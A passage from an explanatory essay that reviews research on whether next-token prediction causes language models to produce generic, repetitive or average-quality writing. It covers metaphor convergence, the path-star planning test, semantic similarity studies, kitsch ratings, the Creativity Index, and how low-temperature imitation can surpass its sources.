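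It is harder to argue that the 30 metaphors used to teach the format cued clichés, because the researchers asked Claude to write creative, non-generic ones. The fine-tuned model still favoured rivers and photographs. However, the general examples may have taught it to write like a helpful assistant, and the metaphors Claude wrote may themselves be typical of chatbots.

These three models may also have learned from chatbot text during pretraining, since all of them came out well after ChatGPT. Web pages from that period contain many chatbot answers, presumably including some that begin with "Sure!" and then mention a river. Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others, which Fortier and colleagues suspect is because its pretraining data contained more text in the style of an assistant. If so, the models would have picked up the sameness in pretraining, but it would have originated in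 the post-training of older models. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help settle this.

Post-training also changed some of the favourites. Llama 3.1's favourite for nostalgia changed from "time machine" to "photograph", and its favourite for language changed from "bridge" to "map". In the Olmo 3 base model's outputs, time was mostly a thief, but in all the paper's samples from its post-trained versions, time was a river. The researchers suggest that a base model has several favourites and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

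Some of the convergence came from decoding. When the researchers removed the top-p limit of 0.9 for the format-only model, the average share of the favourite images fell from 39 to 30 percent.

The study covers only five topics and one kind of task, and all the metaphor tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It shows convincingly that base models have strong preferences that the right opening can reveal, but not that next-token prediction made those preferences stronger than they are in the training text.

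### Larger base models write more varied stories

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models repeated themselves less. If the pretraining objective caused sameness, they should have repeated themselves more, because larger models predict text better. The researchers had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters write stories that began with "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story on eight points, including its setting, genre and main character's name, and the researchers calculated how varied the labels were.

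Stories became more varied with model size among base models, but less varied with size among the post-trained versions. Asking a post-trained model for several different stories at once increased the variety, but not to the base model's level.

"Once upon a time" is a very conventional opening, so a conventional cue doesn't always make a base model's outputs converge. The comparison makes base models look somewhat better than they are, because they often wander off topic, and a story that turns into something else adds variety but isn't good.

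Springer and colleagues think the cause is the narrow range of the post-training examples. In their fine-tuning runs, models wrote less varied stories when they fitted those examples more closely or trained on more of them. Larger models fit the examples better, which would explain why they lose more variety.

Their remedy keeps the range of ideas from pretraining. During pretraining, each document begins with a short description, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure". SFT also gives the model a description of each answer, but trains it to predict only the answer. When somebody asks for a story, the model first writes a description and then a story that fits it. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85 percent of the gap in story diversity between ordinary SFT and the base model. The model learned to write these descriptions in pretraining, so ordinary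 next-token prediction must have taught it a wide range of ideas.

### Text too rare to learn

A model could also become generic because its training data contains too few examples of an unusual style for it to learn. The closest measurement is of rare sentences rather than styles. LeBrun and colleagues found that the models they studied gave too little probability to sentences that weren't in their training data. Such sentences can be perfectly sensible. One about a pond full of Diet Coke, for instance, makes sense even though probably nobody had written it before.

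After about five passes through the training data, the models gave the sentences in it almost exactly the right probabilities, however rare they were. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall for unseen ones, but the improvement then levelled off. Model size mattered less in this experiment. A medium-sized GPT-2 did only slightly better than a small one, and the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

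The missing probability went to garbled text, so the shortfall alone doesn't make a model bland, but it can once decoding removes that text. Suppose common sentences should have 70 percent of the probability and rare ones 30 percent, but the model gives rare sentences only 20 percent and nonsense the other 10. If truncation then removes all the nonsense, common sentences end up with 78 percent and rare ones with 22 percent. Limited data can therefore make unusual writing scarcer than it was in the training text. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect for whole styles in current models, which train on far more text.

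### Failing to plan ahead

Critics also call next-token prediction short-sighted because a model produces one token after another, whereas a mystery writer may choose the murderer before writing the first chapter. Defenders usually answer that, by the chain rule, next-token probabilities can represent any distribution of whole texts, including carefully plotted ones. Critics usually reply that small errors add up. With a 1 percent chance of error per token, a text of 200 tokens has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error.

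Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this reply still assumes the model has learned to predict each token well. They show that training can fail to teach it that, because in standard training the model predicts each token after seeing the correct text before it, even if it would have written something else.

Their test is like finding a route on a map where several separate roads lead out from a central square. The prompt lists the short stretches of road in random order, then names the square and a goal at the end of one road. The model must write every stop from the square to the goal. The route is easy to find by working backwards, because only one road leads back from the goal.

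In training, however, the model is given the correct first stop before it predicts the second. It can then find the stretch of road that begins at the current stop and copy its other end, without using the goal. Once it has learned this shortcut, only predicting the first stop can still train it to plan. Choosing that stop requires tracing the whole road back from the goal, and a method with one wrong step scores no better than a guess, so partial progress doesn't improve the training score. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

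They trained several models on 200,000 maps until they made no mistakes on them. On new maps of the same shape, the models did no better than guessing a road, scoring about 50 percent with two roads and 20 percent with five. If the researchers supplied a wrong first stop, the models nearly always followed that road to its end. Even small models learned the task when they had to write the route backwards. Hiding the correct answer during training, so that a model had to predict all the stops from the map alone, also worked on some of the easier maps, but on most maps it made the task too hard to learn.

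A model that solved the maps would have had a lower loss, so the objective does reward planning here, but training failed to find that solution. Cao and Vempala's theorem about longer passages assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which rules out this kind of failure.

The model picks a road at random, so its failure also isn't blandness. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels can similarly learn to resolve a conflict using the backstory it has already read, without learning to plan that backstory before the conflict begins. Its stories would then contain arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. They admit that this conjecture is hard to test, and it describes bad plotting more than generic writing.

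Later work narrowed the result. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one huge map for all the examples and had the model memorise it instead of reading it in the prompt. Next-token training then worked on maps with up to 50,000 stops, with accuracy as high as 100 percent on roads whose full routes the model had never seen. It worked even when the researchers trained the model on only the first stop of each route. The model had arranged its internal representations so that stops on the same road were close together, which made the right first stop easy to find. The researchers don't know why training produces this arrangement. When they put a new map in each prompt, as in the original test, the models still failed.

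Researchers still use the original test to compare remedies, but not always under the same conditions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that some earlier comparisons used new maps in every batch, which is easier than learning from a fixed set of 200,000. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) adds a branching tree on which the shortcut fails because every step requires a choice. It reports that training a model to predict several future tokens helps with planning, and that both kinds of map are easier to solve by starting from the end.

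An assistant that reasons before it answers can also get around the problem by first writing out the route backwards in its notes. The models in the original test had no such notes to learn from.

### Puns, siblings and random letters

The map test has one right answer, so it is a poor test of creativity. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four small tasks with many right answers. One, Sibling Discovery, is modeled on puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because it connects the shoes with the spies.

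The task uses five "parents" with 500 "children" each, all represented by numbers. Each of the 50,000 training examples lists two children and then the parent they share. The model must produce new examples. Its score counts only outputs that follow the rule, don't appear in the training data and don't repeat one another. In the paper's illustration of eight outputs, three break the rule, two copy training examples and one is a repeat, so the score is two out of eight.

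The simplest method is to choose a parent and then two of its children, which requires learning only 2,500 facts about which child belongs to which parent. But in next-token training, the model predicts the parent last, when both children are already visible and the answer is easy. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the model therefore doesn't learn to choose a parent first and has to learn directly which of about 1.25 million pairs of children can occur together. They expect this to be possible but to require far more data.

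"Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap" compared ordinary next-token training with a mixture that also trained the model to predict all the tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones. With the mixture, Gemma, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, scored nearly five times as high on Sibling Discovery and on a related triangle task. Small transformers gained little or nothing from it. A small diffusion model, which starts with every token hidden and fills them in over many steps, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size.

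The next-token models lost most of their points by copying training examples rather than repeating their own outputs. In one comparison on Sibling Discovery, the small next-token model's correct outputs, including copies from the training data, were more varied throughout training than those of the model that also predicted all the tokens at once. Copying is a problem for originality, but it is different from the convergence that readers complain about in chatbots.

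Gemma did converge, though, when it had no prompt. Even with random sampling, it kept producing much the same output and scored almost nothing. The researchers fixed this by putting ten random, unrelated letters in front of every training example. At test time, new random letters led to varied, original outputs even with greedy decoding, because each output was the model's most probable continuation of a different input.

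Nagarajan and colleagues don't fully understand why this works. They suggest that the letters let the model settle on one idea at the start instead of keeping many possible ideas open at every token. The letters play a similar role to the descriptions that Springer and colleagues have their model write before a story, but have no meaning. The method needs special training, and with a small GPT-2 its advantage on two of the four tasks depended on top-k sampling.

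*Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) tests a different method on the same four tasks. The method adjusts decoding by comparing a model's ordinary predictions with those of a simpler part that looks further ahead. Tuning this adjustment together with the temperature gave higher scores on all four tasks than tuning the temperature alone. The best direction of adjustment differed between tasks, so it isn't a general creativity setting.

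It is unclear how much of this applies to real writing. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the advantage of predicting many tokens to shrink as the training data grows, and a pretrained model has seen a great many puns and stories. They didn't test models that reason before answering or models trained with reinforcement learning. Their only experiment with ordinary text used news summaries. Training large GPT-2 models to predict many tokens at once made the summaries slightly more varied at the same quality on one of two datasets, but the effect was absent or inconsistent elsewhere. The random letters didn't affect how varied the summaries were, perhaps because summarizing requires little invention.

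## Whether generic output means average quality

People who call model writing "average" often mean both that it repeats itself and that it is no better than the average of its training text. The evidence for repetition is much stronger than the evidence for average quality. A model that keeps writing about a lighthouse keeper could still write a good story about one. Post-training made Olmo 3's stories much more alike, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained model's stories to the base model's in over 97 percent of comparisons.

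### How alike the outputs are

The best-known evidence of sameness comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. For the 25 models in the main analysis, a model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

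Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

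These scores overstate the sameness, because any two answers to one request share a topic and usually a language, a length and a tone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Jiang and colleagues' data by comparing answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, which is two to three times the share. The models do converge, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

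Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 note what time was compared to in 750 metaphors from 15 recent models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. In 2,150 metaphors from Jiang and colleagues' models, the figure was 90.2 percent. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of those 2,150 metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues count this against the original paper, although one dominant image means less variety than two.

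Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and some rewording helped. Prompting the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 34 percent of the answers that Claude could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

Neither paper shows what people would have written. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so they might choose that comparison nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

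### Original answers, narrow sets

A comparison with people does exist for standard creativity tests. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different developer. One asks for unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of trousers. Another starts from a given word and asks for a chain of up to 20 associations. The last asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The researchers scored the originality of each set of answers and, separately, how far apart in meaning different people's or models' answers were:

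| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variety: models | Variety: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models scored about as high as people on originality, but their answers varied much less. This is possible because the score measures how far a suggested use is in meaning from the object, not how many others thought of it. If all seven models suggested making a wind chime out of a fork, each would get the same respectable score, with no variety among them. A useless suggestion can also score well if it is far-fetched enough, so these scores are only a rough guide to quality.

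Part of the difference in variety came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the models scored 0.708 and people 0.850, a gap about half as large. Demanding bold and novel answers in the system prompt, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the models' variety from 0.459 to 0.576. Even asking for "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" answers raised it slightly, to 0.492. The models' answers varied least with the ordinary prompt, "You are a helpful assistant".

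Using models from different companies didn't add much variety either. Answers from five versions of Meta's Llama were almost as varied as those from the seven unrelated models (0.441 against 0.445, on a longer list of objects). This conflicts with the earlier study of product ideas, where pooled ideas from four companies' models were almost as diverse as people's. The tasks and measures differ, so mixing models may help with some tasks and not others.

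### Rewriting other people's text

Models can also make people's own writing more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro either rephrase or correct the grammar of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. They scored each text's complexity using five features, including how many words occur only once and how far apart grammatically linked words are. Then they compared the variance of the scores, which measures how much the texts differ in complexity.

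Rewriting reduced this variance by 21 to 50 percent, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, scoring above 0.95 for similarity in 87 percent of cases. Software that guesses an author's characteristics from their writing was about six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten text.

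In the preprint, rewriting by a model did not always reduce variance. When Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories, the variance halved, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when it corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, although this could be chance. GPT-3.5 left a set of personal essays about as varied as before.

Lower variance means the texts became more alike, which could happen because the worst ones improved. If a model turned a thousand uneven stories into a thousand equally rich ones, the variance would be zero. Human copy editors would probably make texts more alike too, at least if someone asked them for "the best syntax and grammar", as one of the prompts did.

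All the models in these comparisons were assistants, so none of this sameness can be traced to next-token prediction alone.

### Stories that readers call kitsch and enjoy

Klinge and colleagues set a high standard for GPT-4o's short stories by comparing them with ten human stories, each about 500 words long, that had all won prizes in a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o summarised each story's premise in a sentence, then wrote a new story of the same length from that sentence without seeing the original.

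In one of the human stories, a man sits on a park bench with a bottle hidden in his jacket. He remembers shouting the name Bella in a playground while other parents picked up their children and hurried away. In GPT-4o's version, a father called Sam sits in the dark with a bottle of whiskey and a stuffed lion, two months after his daughter's death. The reader learns exactly what happened to her, and near the end Sam feels "a flicker of resolve".

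In a pilot study, 60 readers chose the kitschier story in each pair without knowing who had written it. The votes split almost evenly, partly because the readers meant different things by "kitsch". In the main study, 101 readers first picked one of four definitions and then applied it:

| Definition of kitsch | Readers | Votes calling GPT-4o's story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
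| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche or quirky taste | 27 | 42.2% |
| All | 101 | 59.5% |

The overall figure of 59.5 percent depends on how many readers chose each definition. The first two definitions are close to Kulka's criteria, and readers who chose them mostly agreed with Klinge and colleagues that the model writes kitsch. But readers who took "kitsch" to mean bad art usually called the prize-winning human story kitsch.

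Readers also enjoyed GPT-4o's story more in 67 percent of the votes, and the preference was similar under all four definitions of kitsch. Readers who defined kitsch as easy reading preferred the model's story 80 percent of the time when they had called it kitschier, and 52 percent of the time when they had not. Klinge and colleagues conclude that people may like these stories because they are kitsch, and warn researchers not to treat enjoyment as a measure of artistic value.

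That warning is reasonable, but "average" is still a poor description of stories that most readers prefer to competition winners. The result is limited because the study used only ten pairs of very short stories and one model, and people, not GPT-4o, came up with the premises. Other readers may also have different preferences. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study usually preferred human passages to those of prompted models, and this preference reversed only when the models were fine-tuned on an author's books.

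The experiment can't show that next-token prediction causes kitsch, either. Klinge and colleagues credit RLHF with making the stories so pleasing. Jiang and colleagues found another weakness in this kind of training. They collected 25 human judgements of each answer in a set of model answers, and reward models matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed, which is where a single score is least useful.

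### How much of a text is already on the web

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, tried to measure originality without asking readers. Their Creativity Index depends on how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases that already exist on the web. A program looks for every run of at least L consecutive words that also appears in RedPajama, the collection of web documents mentioned earlier. The share of the text's words that lie outside all such runs is its L-uniqueness. The index adds up the L-uniqueness for a range of values of L:

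Creativity Index = Σ L-uniqueness, for L from a to b

Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one eight-word phrase that is on the web, and no other match of five words or more. For L from 5 to 8, the sentence's L-uniqueness is 12/20, or 0.6. For L of 9 or more, it is 1, because no match is that long. The values for L from 5 to 12 add up to 6.4, out of a possible 8. A fuller version of the measure also counts close paraphrases as matches.

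Lu and colleagues compared book excerpts, popular modern poems and famous speeches with texts by models including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. The models wrote each text by continuing from the first sentence of a human work. To be fair to well-known authors, the researchers removed web pages that copied or quoted the human texts. On average, the human authors scored 66.2 percent higher than the models.

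RLHF reduced models' scores by an average of 30.1 percent. Undoing that reduction would raise a score by about 43 percent, so RLHF might account for around two thirds of the gap. However, the two averages may not cover the same models and texts. The effect was larger for exact matches than for paraphrases. Lu and colleagues suggest that RLHF steers models towards particular wording that people like.

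The index measures whether wording is new, which is only one part of good writing. A page of random words would get a nearly perfect score, and a plain sentence in a great novel may score badly. The human texts were also far from average, since they included work by writers such as Hemingway and Dickens. The study is good evidence that these older assistants relied more on existing phrases than professional writers do, but it doesn't show that the assistants wrote no better than the average web page.

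### Why imitation need not stop at the average

There is a mathematical reason to expect average quality from a model that imitates people. Suppose k people contribute equally to the training text in every situation, and person i gives answer y to prompt x with probability fᵢ(y | x). The model with the lowest cross-entropy gives each answer the average of these probabilities:

f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

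If every answer has a quality score, the model's expected score is the average of the k people's expected scores, so it can't be higher than the best person's. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this for plain sampling. This is the soundest form of the claim that imitation leads to middling quality, though individual outputs can still score above or below the average.

Lowering the temperature can make a model play better than the players it copies. Suppose every player finds the best move in a chess position 40 percent of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10 percent of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it does so about 73 percent of the time, and with greedy decoding it always does. The effect is like a vote among the players, in which the best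 move wins because their mistakes are split among six other moves.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three chess networks like Karvonen's on Lichess games, limiting the players' ratings to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a level of around 1500, well above anyone in their training games, but they did this only at low temperatures.

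Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players' games, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

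So choosing the most probable output, the supposed cause of mediocrity in the original argument, made these models better than the people they imitated. Their moves were as generic as possible, in the sense of "most frequent". Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit for language models answering questions about Wikipedia passages.

### When the majority is wrong

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied. This group's games were less varied in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Many players share the remaining errors, so a majority vote keeps them.

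Low temperatures can make answers worse when many people share the same error. If 60 percent of people believe the same myth and 40 percent know the truth, a model that matches those proportions gives the right answer 40 percent of the time with plain sampling and never with greedy decoding.

Good chess players tend to agree on the best move, while mistakes are scattered. In creative writing, however, the best metaphors are often rare. Many people would compare time to a river, while a brilliant comparison may occur to only one writer. A majority vote would therefore remove brilliant comparisons along with spelling mistakes. This helps explain how a model's prose can be more competent than most people's and still be full of clichés.

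A model can do better than its sources by means other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two of these in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts about fictional people and places. They first confirmed the effect of voting. When each of 100 simulated experts knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

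Next, they gave the experts different specialities. A model can then learn mainly from the people who know a subject, if those people write more about it than others do. Suppose a cryptographer is right about cryptography 90 percent of the time and about law 10 percent of the time, and a lawyer is the reverse. If each writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject, an ideal model with plain sampling is right 82 percent of the time on both (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Across both subjects, each expert is right only 50 percent of the time. The proof about averages doesn't apply because the two experts no longer contribute equally to every subject.

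In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't understand. Abreu and colleagues point out that this method can work where voting fails, because people outside a field often share the same misconceptions about it.

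The hardest test required combining facts when no single expert knew all of them. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that place. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. These small, artificial tests of factual knowledge don't show that a model can combine two novelists' strengths in the same way.

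Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts, but in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with help from Claude Fable. Under the conjecture, if a polynomial map is reversible near every point, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the three-dimensional counterexample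 with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. These results refute any general claim that systems built on next-token predictors can produce only average work. But such systems also have further training and can search through many attempts, so the results don't show how far prediction alone would have got.
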